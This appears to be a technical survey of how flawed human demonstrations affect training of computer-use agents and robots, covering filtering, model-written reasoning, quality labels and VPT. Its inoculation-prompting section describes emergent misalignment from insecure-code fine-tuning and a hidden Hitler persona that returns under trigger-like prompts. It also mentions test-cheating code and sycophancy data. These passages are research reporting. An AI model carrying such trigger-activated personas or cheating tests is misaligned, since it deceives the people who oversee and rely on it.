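Suppose the expense worker types "412.50" into the amount field. The recorder logs twelve events, a key press and a key release for each of the six characters. OpenCUA's rules combine them into a single action that writes the text. The rules also turn Ctrl and C pressed together into one shortcut, two quick clicks into a double-click, and a run of wheel movements in one direction into one scroll with the total distance. The finished recording uses about a dozen kinds of action, including one that ends the task and marks it as a success or failure. Roughly 60% of the actions are clicks.

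These rules also determine which human errors can reach the agent. Merging removes the wandering mouse path. It also removes most pauses, because the merged sequence keeps the order of actions but not their timing. The click on "Clear form" remains as an ordinary click. Merging therefore removes much of the execution noise that filters for robot data are designed to detect, but it keeps the errors that changed what was on the screen.

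### A screenshot from before the pointer moved

A screenshot taken at the moment of a click shows the model where to click, because the pointer is already on the button. A model that learns to follow the pointer would also score well on test recordings with the same fault, so the developer might notice the problem only when the agent runs on its own.

OpenCUA's software pairs each click with a frame from before the mouse began to move. After the last recorded action, it adds a final frame and the action that ends the task.

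Some menus open only when the pointer rests on them, so a frame from before the pointer moves may not show the item the person clicked. *UI-Mate*, Tencent's system for repairing human recordings, replaces a frame only when a check finds a fault. If no frame in its buffer fixes the fault, it searches a limited stretch of the original video. It runs the check again on every replacement.

### What the agent learns from a wrong step

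OpenCUA next passes each recording to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which it uses in three roles. As a reflector, the model compares the screens before and after each step and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. If it was not, the model explains why, and training skips that step. As a generator, it writes the reasoning that could have led to each action, using the earlier reflections. As a summarizer, it replaces vague task descriptions with precise ones and scores the recording for difficulty, efficiency and fit with the task.

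In the expense recording, the reflector should reject the clicks on "Reports", "Approvals" and "Clear form". The agent would learn to click "Cancel", with reasoning that includes the misclick and the plan to attach the receipt next. The misclick should stay in the history, because without it the confirmation box would appear for no visible reason.

The reflector would probably accept the choice of March because, like a human reviewer, it would need to know the date of the request to spot the error. The generator would then have to explain the choice and would probably find a plausible reason, so the agent would learn the wrong month along with an argument for it.

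Any method that writes reasoning after the action can leak the answer, much as a late screenshot does, because the model is given the action it must justify. Wang and colleagues even mark the clicked point in red and supply an enlarged image of the area to help the model describe the target accurately. *UI-Mate* also uses a teacher model to write reasoning for human actions, but it rejects reasoning that doesn't match the action or that reveals information the agent would not have.

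### How much the reasoning added

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks on Ubuntu Linux in which a program checks the result.

| Recordings used | Reasoning added | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| About 27,000 | None | 4.4% |
| 17,000 | Short | 11.5% |
| 17,000 | Long, with reflection | 15.3% |
| About 27,000 | Long, one level of detail | 13.1% |
| About 27,000 | Long, three levels of detail | 18.5% |

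All the results with reasoning come from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training on bare pairs of screenshots and actions worked poorly, even with many recordings. Training on 7,000 recordings with the complete method gave a result of 9.8%, more than twice the result from 27,000 bare recordings. Writing the reasoning cost about 60 cents per task, and making the recording cost about 90 cents.

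Wang and colleagues conjecture that the rise from 11.5% to 15.3% came from better self-correction. The experiment can't establish this, because the two versions differ in more than their treatment of errors. Both contain model-written reasoning, but the longer version adds planning, memory of earlier steps and descriptions of what changed on the screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the longer version, was also much more capable than the model being trained. Some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model, which would happen even if the recordings contained no mistakes.

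To isolate the effect of the mistakes, a researcher could write the same kind of reasoning for recordings with and without them, then train one model on each set. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their results also show that the form of the reasoning can matter more than reflection. Mixing reasoning at three levels of detail instead of using one raised success by 5.4 points without changing the recordings or their errors, while reflective reasoning raised it by 3.8 points.

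The 3.8 points correspond to about 14 tasks, and chance could account for some of them. Three runs of another OpenCUA model under identical settings scored 23.1%, 23.9% and 26.2%. Wang and colleagues found that even a different date on the computer could change the steps an agent took.

Training on reasoning written by another model does not always raise an agent's success rate. He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without it in *WebSTAR*, using runs by an OpenAI computer-use model instead of human recordings. On web tasks, their 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 43.3% of single attempts with reasoning and 44.8% without. With reasoning, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeded rose from 57.2% to 64.2%. This slightly supports the view that the content of OpenCUA's reasoning mattered, but the two studies used different tasks, data and reasoning.

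The agents in OpenCUA's 2025 ablations failed more than 80% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues' largest model later reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. In August 2026 *UI-Mate*, with 27 billion parameters, reached 77.0%. Reflective reasoning may add less to a model that already completes three tasks in four, or it may help with the long tasks the model still fails.

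### Human mistakes and the agent's own

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, came closer to measuring what models learn from human mistakes. They divided AgentNet into steps whose reasoning reflects on an error and steps where it doesn't, and collected both kinds from AI agents as well. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on separate sets of 100,000 steps, changing only where the steps came from.

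| Ordinary steps | Steps reflecting on errors | Notices an error | Recovers and finishes | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 model-made | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 model-made | 10,000 model-made | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The columns on noticing and recovering come from a separate test of 1,216 cases, in which the agent takes over a task after something has gone wrong. Reflections on human mistakes raised success on OSWorld by 0.8 points, or about three tasks, while reflections on agents' mistakes raised it by 3.5 points. Every version contained model-written reasoning, so the 0.8 points are a better estimate than OpenCUA's 3.8 of what human mistakes add.

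Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes. They examined about 1,500 runs by 12 agents and compared the errors with those in existing training data. The errors in the training data were mostly execution slips that were obvious at once, such as a click that did nothing. The agents more often misjudged their plan or progress, and these errors became visible only several steps later. Practice at correcting a misclick does little to help an agent that has spent ten steps editing the wrong file. DAgger uses a similar idea by collecting corrections in the situations that the policy itself reaches.

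The larger gain has other possible explanations. The agents worked on cloud machines set up like those in OSWorld, while AgentNet's annotators used their own computers. The model-made recoveries also came from agents that had received advice about what went wrong. Both differences could have made the model-made steps more useful for this test, regardless of any errors they contained.

In the model-made data, the success rate peaked when 10% of the steps reflected on an error. At 30%, the success rate fell to 14.8%, below the result with no such steps. The researchers also observed trained agents spending steps on needless reflection.

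An agent that notices more errors does not necessarily recover from more of them. In the test of 1,216 cases, OpenCUA-7B noticed 46.3% of errors and UI-TARS-1.5-7B noticed 38.0%. But when the models took control five steps after the mistake, OpenCUA-7B completed 19.0% of the tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 23.3%. Training on reflective reasoning may teach an agent to comment on its mistakes more readily than to correct them.

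### Extending a few recordings and repairing many

In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) built an agent called PC Agent-E from only 312 human recordings, which two people made in a day. After each task, the annotator could discard the recording or change the task description to match what they had done. The researchers then used simple rules to remove faulty steps and recordings, but did no further checking, reasoning that people are proficient with computers. That assumption is generous, given that 5% to 16% of the recordings in two phone datasets failed to reach their goal.

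Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for the human actions and then proposed other reasonable actions for each recorded screen, turning the 312 recordings into 27,000 training examples. Judging by the published lengths, the recordings contained about 2,900 steps, so roughly nine in ten examples teach an action Claude proposed. Nobody carried out these proposals, and the history in every example comes from the human's recording.

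PC Agent-E scored 141% higher than the model it started from on a set of 141 Windows tasks, and 10% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also did better than agents trained on the human recordings alone or on 3,120 complete runs by Claude. The human recordings must therefore have contributed something that Claude's own runs lacked, perhaps a sensible sequence of screens. The method also reduces the influence of human slips, because a misclick is only one of about nine example actions for its screen. But the misclick still determines the next screen, and it remains in the history of every later example from that recording.

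*UI-Mate* uses human recordings alongside agent runs, because agent runs favor tasks that agents can already do. Automatic rules check that each recorded action agrees with its parameters. A model then checks whether the person completed the task and whether each action fits the visible change on screen. The system repairs bad screenshots where it can, and removes a recording only if it cannot be repaired or the recording tool has contaminated it. A teacher model adds reasoning and descriptions but cannot alter the human's actions.

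Repairing demonstrations before filtering them keeps rare workflows that a strict filter would discard. Repair works best for recording errors, because a better screenshot can't correct a demonstrator's mistake, such as choosing March. *UI-Mate*'s score of 77.0% doesn't measure the value of the repairs, because the model also learned from agents' runs and reinforcement learning, and it started from a newer model than OpenCUA did.

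The same system can show the agent a recording while it works. For these demonstrations, annotators finish any incomplete work and cut out loops of error and recovery, though such loops can be worth keeping in training data. The agent treats the demonstration as advice and follows the current screen if the two conflict. Across 30 difficult OSWorld tasks, a demonstration of the same task raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%, though scores fell on four tasks. Stronger agents produced the first versions of these demonstrations, and people then edited them.

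### Rewriting the task to fit the recording

If an annotator asked to "file last month's expenses" files March's instead, changing the instruction to "file March's expenses" makes the recording a correct demonstration. This removes the intent mismatch without a new recording. The annotator is well placed to make the change because only they know what they meant to do. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, describes a similar method called AgentHER, which relabels agents' runs in hindsight.

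However, annotators can only fix mismatches they notice. The expense worker, who believes last month was March, would see nothing to change. OpenCUA's summarizer might still correct the record by replacing "last month" with "March", which is more precise and matches what happened on the screen, but it would not detect the worker's misunderstanding.

Rewriting also removes the part of the task that the worker got wrong, because the new request states which month the manager means and the agent no longer has to work it out. If developers rewrite every request that people misread, the agent gets less practice with the requests that most need interpretation. *UI-Mate* points out that users write short instructions that omit details, and that agents fill in those details differently between runs. Training on precise descriptions won't prepare an agent for such instructions.

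A description based on the recording can also turn an accident into a goal. A model given a recording of the worker opening "Reports" and "Approvals" might write that the task is to check both pages before filing a claim. The detour would then count as correct, and a later check of the recording against its description would not catch it. Storing the original request beside the new one would at least let researchers count the misreadings and restore the harder version. The ablations by Wang and colleagues and by He, Jin and Liu do not test changes to task descriptions, so it is unclear whether saving these recordings is worth the lost practice.

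### Whole runs, single steps and recovered errors

Developers disagree about how much of a flawed run an agent should imitate. They have tested the options mainly on AI agents' runs, which are cheaper to produce than human recordings and often come with an automatic check of the result.

The simplest rule is to keep successful runs and discard the rest. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a system that trains agents to do machine-learning research, supports this rule. Training only on model-made runs that beat a reference solution worked better than training on all runs or applying a looser cutoff. But a run can succeed by luck or despite bad steps. *ClawTrack* (2026) therefore keeps a model-made run only if its result is correct and its steps score at least 0.65 on average for quality.

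*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares the two criteria, again with model-made runs. An agent trained on runs chosen for good behavior scored 30.66 overall, and one trained on runs chosen for good results scored 26.13. The second agent also completed no successful training runs in two settings, but it improved results in 8 of 12 settings, compared with 7 for the first. With so few settings, the experiment gives only weak support to either criterion.

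Programs that judge whether a task succeeded can also be wrong. *UI-Mate* used a language model to audit such programs after they had all passed an automatic test, and about 18% still did not match their task instructions. The most common fault was excessive strictness, which would make a filter discard good runs.

He, Chawla and colleagues judged individual steps instead. They started with about 21,000 runs by the OpenAI model and kept the 13,338 that another model classified as successful. A third model, o4-mini, then scored every step from 0 to 10, lowering the score if it could identify a better action. Fewer than half the steps in those runs passed. The failure rate overstates the rate of outright errors, because a harmless but inefficient step could also fail.

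The researchers left the failed steps in the history but removed them from the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ m_n log π_θ(a_n | I, h_n, s_n)

Here a_n is the reasoning and action at step n, I is the instruction, h_n is the history and s_n is the recent screen. The mask m_n is 1 if the step scored above 5 and 0 otherwise. For the expense worker, the misclick would have a mask of 0 and the click on "Cancel" a mask of 1. A step with a mask of 0 has no effect on the loss, so the agent doesn't learn from the mask to avoid the misclick.

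Training on all 97,000 steps of the successful runs gave an average success rate of 29.9% across ten websites. Training on only the 46,000 steps that passed gave 39.6%. Another test used 100,000 steps at each cutoff. Success rose from 29.7% with a cutoff of 2 to 43.3% with a cutoff of 5, and stricter cutoffs brought no further gain.

This method keeps recoveries within successful runs, as OpenCUA does with human recordings. *RSI-Prime* (2026) also keeps failed attempts inside model-made runs if the final result is good enough. Developers can therefore resolve much of the apparent conflict between removing errors and keeping them by separating the actions the agent should imitate from the history it should see.

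Whether to use runs that failed altogether is less settled. Bin and colleagues warn that keeping only successes can remove the interactions that teach an agent how to recover. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) don't judge a run by success alone, because a failed run may contain a useful diagnosis. They kept 2,852 of about 3,070 model-generated runs. Their agent improved by 14.2 points on a test of command-line tasks, but that gain reflects the whole dataset, not this choice alone.

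Bu and colleagues used a system that returned to the moment of an error, gave an agent advice and let it try again. They then trained an agent on correct steps from both successful and failed runs. Compared with ordinary runs made on a similar budget, adding these recoveries raised the share of OSWorld tasks that the trained agent completed in all four attempts from 8.6% to 12.1%. The average success rate rose less, from 18.1% to 19.5%. Recovery data seems to have helped mainly by making the agent more consistent.

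The gains from step-level filtering may be smaller with human recordings, which probably contain fewer bad steps. In a check of 100 steps scored by o4-mini, the model had rejected 37 of the 48 steps that human reviewers rejected and 16 of the 52 they accepted. If a grader with the same error rates scored 1,000 steps recorded from people, 100 of them bad, it would reject about 77 of the bad steps and about 277 of the 900 good ones. The share of bad steps would fall from 10% to about 4% among the steps kept, but more than three-quarters of the rejected steps would be good.

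A developer can replace lost steps by running an agent again, but rare human workflows are harder to replace. Most of o4-mini's disagreements with the human checkers involved steps that were exploratory but not wrong. People take many such steps when learning an unfamiliar program, as do agents when trying to recover from their own mistakes.

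## Experiments that keep flawed examples and label them

Developers can also keep every recording and tell the policy how good each one is, a method called quality conditioning. The policy becomes π(a | s, q), where q is a label such as "good" or "bad" that the model receives along with the observation. Training minimizes the usual loss over all the recordings:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s, q)

When the agent is put to work, the developer sets q to "good" every time.

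Suppose 100 people each record a robot arm carrying an object to a box. Halfway there, 50 keep the gripper closed and 50 open it too early and drop the object. Without labels, the loss is lowest when the policy opens the gripper at that point with probability 0.5. With correct labels, the policy learns a separate rule for each label and never drops the object when given the good label.

If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, 45 sound recordings and 5 drops carry the label "good", so a policy that samples its actions drops the object 10% of the time. One that takes the most likely action still never drops it. The damage depends on where the wrong labels fall and on how common drops are:

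| Recordings and labels | Chance of a drop when sampling |
|---|---|
| 50 drops, no labels | 50% |
| 50 drops, correct labels | 0% |
| 50 drops, a tenth of labels wrong at random | 10% |
| 50 drops, ten wrong labels, all on drops | 17% |
| 90 drops, a tenth of labels wrong at random | 50% |

Using the same labels to discard the "bad" recordings would give the same percentages, so keeping the flawed recordings doesn't help at the moment of the drop. Any gain comes from the other moments, because all 100 recordings show how to find, approach and grip the object, and a network can use what it learns under one label when it acts under the other.

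Giving a whole recording one label can hide useful behavior. Some people who drop an object pick it up again and finish the task, but if every recording with a drop is labeled "bad", their recoveries are too. A policy conditioned on the "good" label then has no examples under that label of what to do after a drop. Labeling shorter segments avoids this, since the drop can be labeled "bad" and the recovery "good".

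### Labeling actions by estimated progress

At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025, *π\*0.6*) used labels for single actions in a large robot model. They first trained a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They then estimated each action's advantage, which is how much more progress followed than the value function had predicted. If the prediction falls from 400 remaining steps to 340 after one second (50 steps) of movement, the robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +10. If the operator fumbles and the prediction rises from 400 to 420 in that time, the advantage is −70.

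The robot model receives this estimate as a line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The cutoff varies by task and is high enough that "negative" often marks ordinary behavior rather than mistakes. According to the paper's appendix, about 30% of the human demonstrations counted as positive in the first stage of training, which used tens of thousands of hours of recordings. For the robot's own later attempts, the share was generally about 40%, but it was only 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced reliable but slow policies.

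During training the researchers left the label out 30% of the time, so the model also learned how people act on average. This allows a developer to exaggerate the difference between good and average behavior:

π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · [π(a | s, good) / π(a | s)]^β

Setting β = 1 gives the labeled policy. In the example with 50 drops and a tenth of the labels wrong, β = 2 cuts the chance of a drop from 10% to about 1%. Raising β can't correct a mistake that is more common under the "good" label than in the data as a whole. Amin and colleagues found that high values could make the robot's motions too aggressive.

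After the first stage, the researchers trained the model on demonstrations of one task, let it practice, and trained it again on the results. Expert operators sometimes took over to correct it. The researchers labeled all these corrections positive, which they consider reasonable if experts always correct well, but they note that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. They also labeled all the carefully collected demonstrations of the task positive, because this worked slightly better than using estimated labels.

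Adding the practice data and corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 recordings with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own labeled failures.

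To compare labeling with a method closer to filtering, the researchers used the same practice data to train a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which gives little or no weight to actions with low advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts but worked much more slowly than the policy trained with labels. The comparison favors labeling, but the slower policy also started from a model whose first stage of training had no labels. Most of the improvement in these experiments came from a robot's attempts, whose errors may differ from people's.

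### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

The company's next model provides more direct evidence about human recordings. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, gave each recording three kinds of label:

- its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps
- a quality score from 1 to 5
- whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask

The length label comes from the log. People added the quality and mistake labels, marking mistakes only coarsely. The training data included failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and attempts by earlier models. When running the robot, the researchers always request quality 5 and no mistake. They set the length to the 15th percentile for the task, so that the robot works about as fast as in the fastest recordings.

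The researchers tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts, using human operators' recordings ranked by speed and fold quality. They trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each with and without labels. As they added worse recordings, performance kept improving with labels but could decline without them.

This experiment is the best evidence here for labeling flawed human demonstrations, because both versions used the same data and task. But it covers only one task, and the researchers added or removed all the labels together. Some of the benefit may come just from asking for speed. Removing the labels lowered performance on every task in a wider set, with the largest losses in successes per hour. A developer whose recordings are slow but correct can therefore expect more from this method than one whose recordings contain wrong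 decisions.

Speed labels don't require recordings at different speeds. *TempoVLA* (2026) describes a robot model trained on artificially sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings, with the speed as an input. The policy can run faster or slower on command, and it also improved at normal speed. These labels are correct because the speed is set when each version is made, but no similar method reliably labels whether an operator understood the task.

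### Earlier uses in chess and language models

Chess games come with quality labels, because sites calculate a rating for each player from game results. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes models meant to predict human moves at particular skill levels, including errors, rather than to win. They were tested on nine rating ranges from 1100 to 1900.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) instead gives one model the player's rating as an input. A separate label for every rating would leave too few games for each and would hide the fact that players rated 1500 and 1505 are nearly alike. The model, Allie, therefore learns one label for a very weak player, rated 500, and one for a very strong player, rated 3000, and blends them. For a rating k, the weak label has weight

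γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

and the strong label has weight 1 − γ. A player rated 1500 gets 60% of the weak label and 40% of the strong one. A robot developer could blend labels for operators' skill in the same way, if there were a comparable measure of it.

A rating describes the player, not the move, so a strong player's blunder carries a high label. A rating also leaves out much about how a person plays. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) note in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that models based on skill level capture the habits of a population but not those of individual champions. Their model adds a learned label for each champion.

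*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used labels of this kind in the first stage of training a language model. In its method, called conditional training, a program scores each sentence or line of a document and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When the model writes, it starts from the "good" marker. Raising the score required for "good" leaves fewer segments with that marker, much as a stricter filter leaves less data. The method somewhat reduced the model's general ability, and the researchers suspected this was because the model had rarely seen text without markers. They suggested including some unmarked text, which resembles Physical Intelligence's practice of sometimes leaving out the label.

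### Asking for the flaw during training

Another approach, inoculation prompting, labels flawed examples with an instruction that asks for the flaw, then omits that instruction when the model is used. Researchers developed it partly because fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can change its behavior far outside the task, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

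In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the resulting model answered in English when tested without the instruction, but still often used capitals. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without the instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Of their tests, this one most resembles a dataset in which a developer has identified the flawed recordings.

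They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code, on answers that cheat a scoring rule, and on odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, training with the instruction led to far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions once the instruction was removed. The model trained on insecure code still wrote it, because the instruction described malice in general and not that specific flaw.

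Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed answer less surprising, so training on it changes the model's general behavior less. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.5 after a request for bad code. The loss on that answer is 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Consistent with this explanation, an instruction of similar length and style that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect.

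Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, aimed at the flaw itself, in four settings:

- **Code that cheats a test.** Every training solution passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of the four instructions tried, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training.
- **A misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.** Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that training on this pattern had cost.
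- **Flattery in math.** The user's proposed answer was always right in training, so the model learned to agree even with wrong ones. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy.
- **Hostile replies on Reddit.** Four of the five instructions asking for hostility made the trained model's replies less hostile.

The results depended heavily on wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend testing candidate instructions on the model before training, because those that bring out the flaw most strongly then tend to suppress it best afterwards. This correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions affected the untrained model, so the test could not rank them.

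Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The method made two of the six models tested more likely to produce the flaw when asked to.

### Behavior that comes back

Later work found that the suppressed behavior can return without anyone asking for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona with 90 examples among about 3,000 ordinary ones. They inoculated some models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. Nine of ten inoculated models almost never did so without the instruction, but did so close to 100% of the time with it. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back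 at substantial rates. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and only very similar prompts could undo it.

Diluting bad data with good data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for answers in a template that looked like code, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. Some misalignment appeared with this template even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. For a model trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced the rate to 0.41%.

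The source of the flawed answers also matters. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Dubiński and colleagues found that self-written answers had a similar benefit in a second model but not in a third. Human recordings are never the model's own output, so they are probably closer to the case where another model wrote the answers.

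Studies from later in 2026 support the idea that the behavior returns when a prompt resembles the training context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that restore the behavior most strongly produce internal states closer to those produced by the original instruction. Similarity between internal states predicted the behavior's return better than similarity between the prompts' text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label and found that telling the model the word did not apply often still triggered the behavior. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a proposed remedy, which is to train the model to give its normal, clean answers even when the instruction is present.

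The researchers constructed most of these flawed examples or had models write them. People wrote the Reddit replies, but the researchers selected them for being both persuasive and toxic. In nearly every experiment the flaw was frequent, consistent and easy to describe in a sentence, whereas errors in human logs usually have none of these properties. The experiments also tested only written answers, so they do not show that training on misclicks or clumsy robot grasps makes an agent behave badly elsewhere. The answers expressing odd artistic tastes show that flawed data can have broad effects without being malicious, but those answers were consistently strange, unlike occasional slips.

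The method can still be adapted to some human errors. If a worker opened two wrong menus along the way, a developer could add "look through the menus first" to the instruction for that recording. Rewriting a task to fit its recording works similarly, since the new request accounts for the recorded action.

### Labeling or removing

Labeling suits recordings that are slow or clumsy but otherwise sound. Filters sometimes discard many good steps, as GPT-4o did when cleaning Android in the Wild, whereas a good step mislabeled "bad" can at least help the model understand the screen. Labels also let a developer change the requested quality without retraining the model. In the laundry experiment, the worse human recordings kept helping a labeled model past the point where they could harm an unlabeled one.

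Including bad examples may also help a policy learn which actions lead to failures such as dropping an object, which it can't learn from successes alone. The experiments with robots don't separate this benefit from that of having more data. The benefit also depends on the flawed behavior being visible to the model. If an example is labeled "bad" because of a late screenshot or a misrecorded click position, the error is in the recording, not the person's behavior, and it makes more sense to repair or remove the recording.

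Removing flawed examples is easier to justify when the behavior would be dangerous. A policy trained on labeled examples has learned how to drop the object and will do so if q is "bad". In a robot, the developer's software can set the label and prevent users from changing it. But a computer-use agent reads instructions and web pages written by other people, and the inoculation experiments suggest that text resembling a label could have some of the label's effect. Deleting the examples prevents the agent from learning the behavior from them, although other data may still contain it. If a developer keeps them, tests should include prompts and screens that resemble the flawed recordings, because Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe on standard questions.

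Both methods depend on someone recognizing the flaw, and labels can make a policy repeat an unrecognized flaw more often. Suppose 20 of 100 workers file the wrong month, and finish quickly because they don't check the date. A reviewer then marks the fastest 40 recordings as high quality, including all 20 with the error. A policy that samples its actions will file the wrong month 20% of the time if trained without labels, and 50% of the time if trained with them and conditioned on the high-quality label.

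## Reports from large data-collection programs

Developers can filter or label only the recordings they have, and the quality of those recordings depends on earlier choices about whom to record, what to ask of them and how to pay them. Large programs mostly use four arrangements. The problems listed for each are expected from the evidence so far, not measured.

| Arrangement | Does the recording come with a goal? | Problems to expect |
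|---|---|---|
| Contractors doing set tasks | Yes | Unfamiliar tools, misread instructions, haste |
| Employees doing their ordinary work | No | Unknown goals, interruptions, private material |
| Operators in robot-training centers | Yes | Differences in speed, habits that colleagues share |
| Videos from the internet | Sometimes a title | Missing actions, edits, logos over the picture |

Reports from these programs are good evidence of what developers did and paid for, but weaker evidence of cause and effect. A company that has collected data one way for months rarely collects it again another way for comparison.

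### Minecraft videos from the internet

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on online videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The videos show the screen but not the player's key presses and mouse movements, so behavior cloning has no actions to copy. The researchers therefore paid contractors to play the game and recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a second model, an inverse dynamics model, to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The second model then labeled the online videos with actions, and the agent learned from those labels by behavior cloning.

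The researchers found the videos with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and dropped those whose titles or descriptions contained words like "multiplayer" or "timelapse". This left about 270,000 hours. Five crowd workers then sorted 8,800 still images into clean survival-mode play, survival-mode play with overlays such as a channel logo, and everything else. A classifier trained on these images checked three frames per second of every video. The researchers kept only the clean stretches of five seconds or more from videos in which at least 80% of frames were clean, which left about 70,000 hours.

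"Clean" here describes the picture. The filter excluded video with logos or webcam images on the screen, regardless of the player's skill. Baker and colleagues filtered mainly to save computing time, and expected that a large enough model with enough data would also have handled the unclean video. The program therefore shows that an agent can learn from a large collection not screened for skill, but it doesn't show what such screening would have added.

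The inferred actions introduced recording errors of their own. On contractors' recordings held back from training, the labeling model got 90.6% of key presses right, and it may have done worse on online videos, which look different. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers trained several labeling models on different amounts of contractor play, then trained a new agent on each model's labels. Agents crafted nothing unless the labeling model had learned from at least 10 hours of play. Crafting improved up to about 100 hours, which would have cost $2,000, and hardly at all beyond that. Theory predicts that better labels will stop helping past a certain accuracy if the errors are scattered over many actions, but the experiment did not check whether they were, and each result comes from a single training run.

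### Why the researchers removed idle moments

People did nothing in 35% of frames, while they waited for something in the game, paused between actions or fetched a glass of water. Early versions of the agent did nothing far more often, frequently in more than 95% of frames.

At 35% idle, people produce about 0.54 idle frames for every active one, while at 95% the agent produces 19. If the agent started pauses as often per active frame as people did, its average pause would have to last about 35 times as long. One likely cause is that a pause leaves the screen nearly unchanged, and an idle frame is usually followed by another. The robots that Zeng and colleagues watched hovering over a table leg had a similar problem.

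Baker and colleagues removed idle frames from the training data, which generally helped and raised the rates of every kind of crafting they measured. For their largest models, they removed all idle frames, but they later found that removing only runs of three or more (at least 0.15 seconds) worked slightly better. Some of the removed frames showed correct behavior, such as waiting for a furnace to finish. The filter still helped because the agent could not reproduce the waiting in the right proportion.

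Idling can also come from the design of the model. Suppose that in some situation half the players press "forward" and "attack" together, and the other half press "left" and "drop". A model that chooses each key independently gives all four keys a probability of 0.5, so it presses nothing one time in sixteen, although no player did that. An early version of the agent worked this way and often idled even after the researchers had removed every idle frame from its data. They fixed the problem by having the model choose combinations of keys. Hesitation in an agent is therefore a reason to check the model as well as the demonstrators.

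### What the contractors' recordings added

The contractors earned $20 an hour and needed no Minecraft experience. At first the only instruction was to play as they normally would. Later the researchers set tasks, including building a basic house in 10 minutes, which produced about 420 hours of recordings for around $8,000.

The agent trained only on online videos made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A crafting table is an early step toward most other tools. The researchers then continued training the agent on one of two smaller datasets:

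- **House building.** After training on the 420 hours of contractor play, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables and began making wooden and stone tools.
- **Early play from the videos.** After training on about 3,000 hours from the opening minutes of online games, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills.

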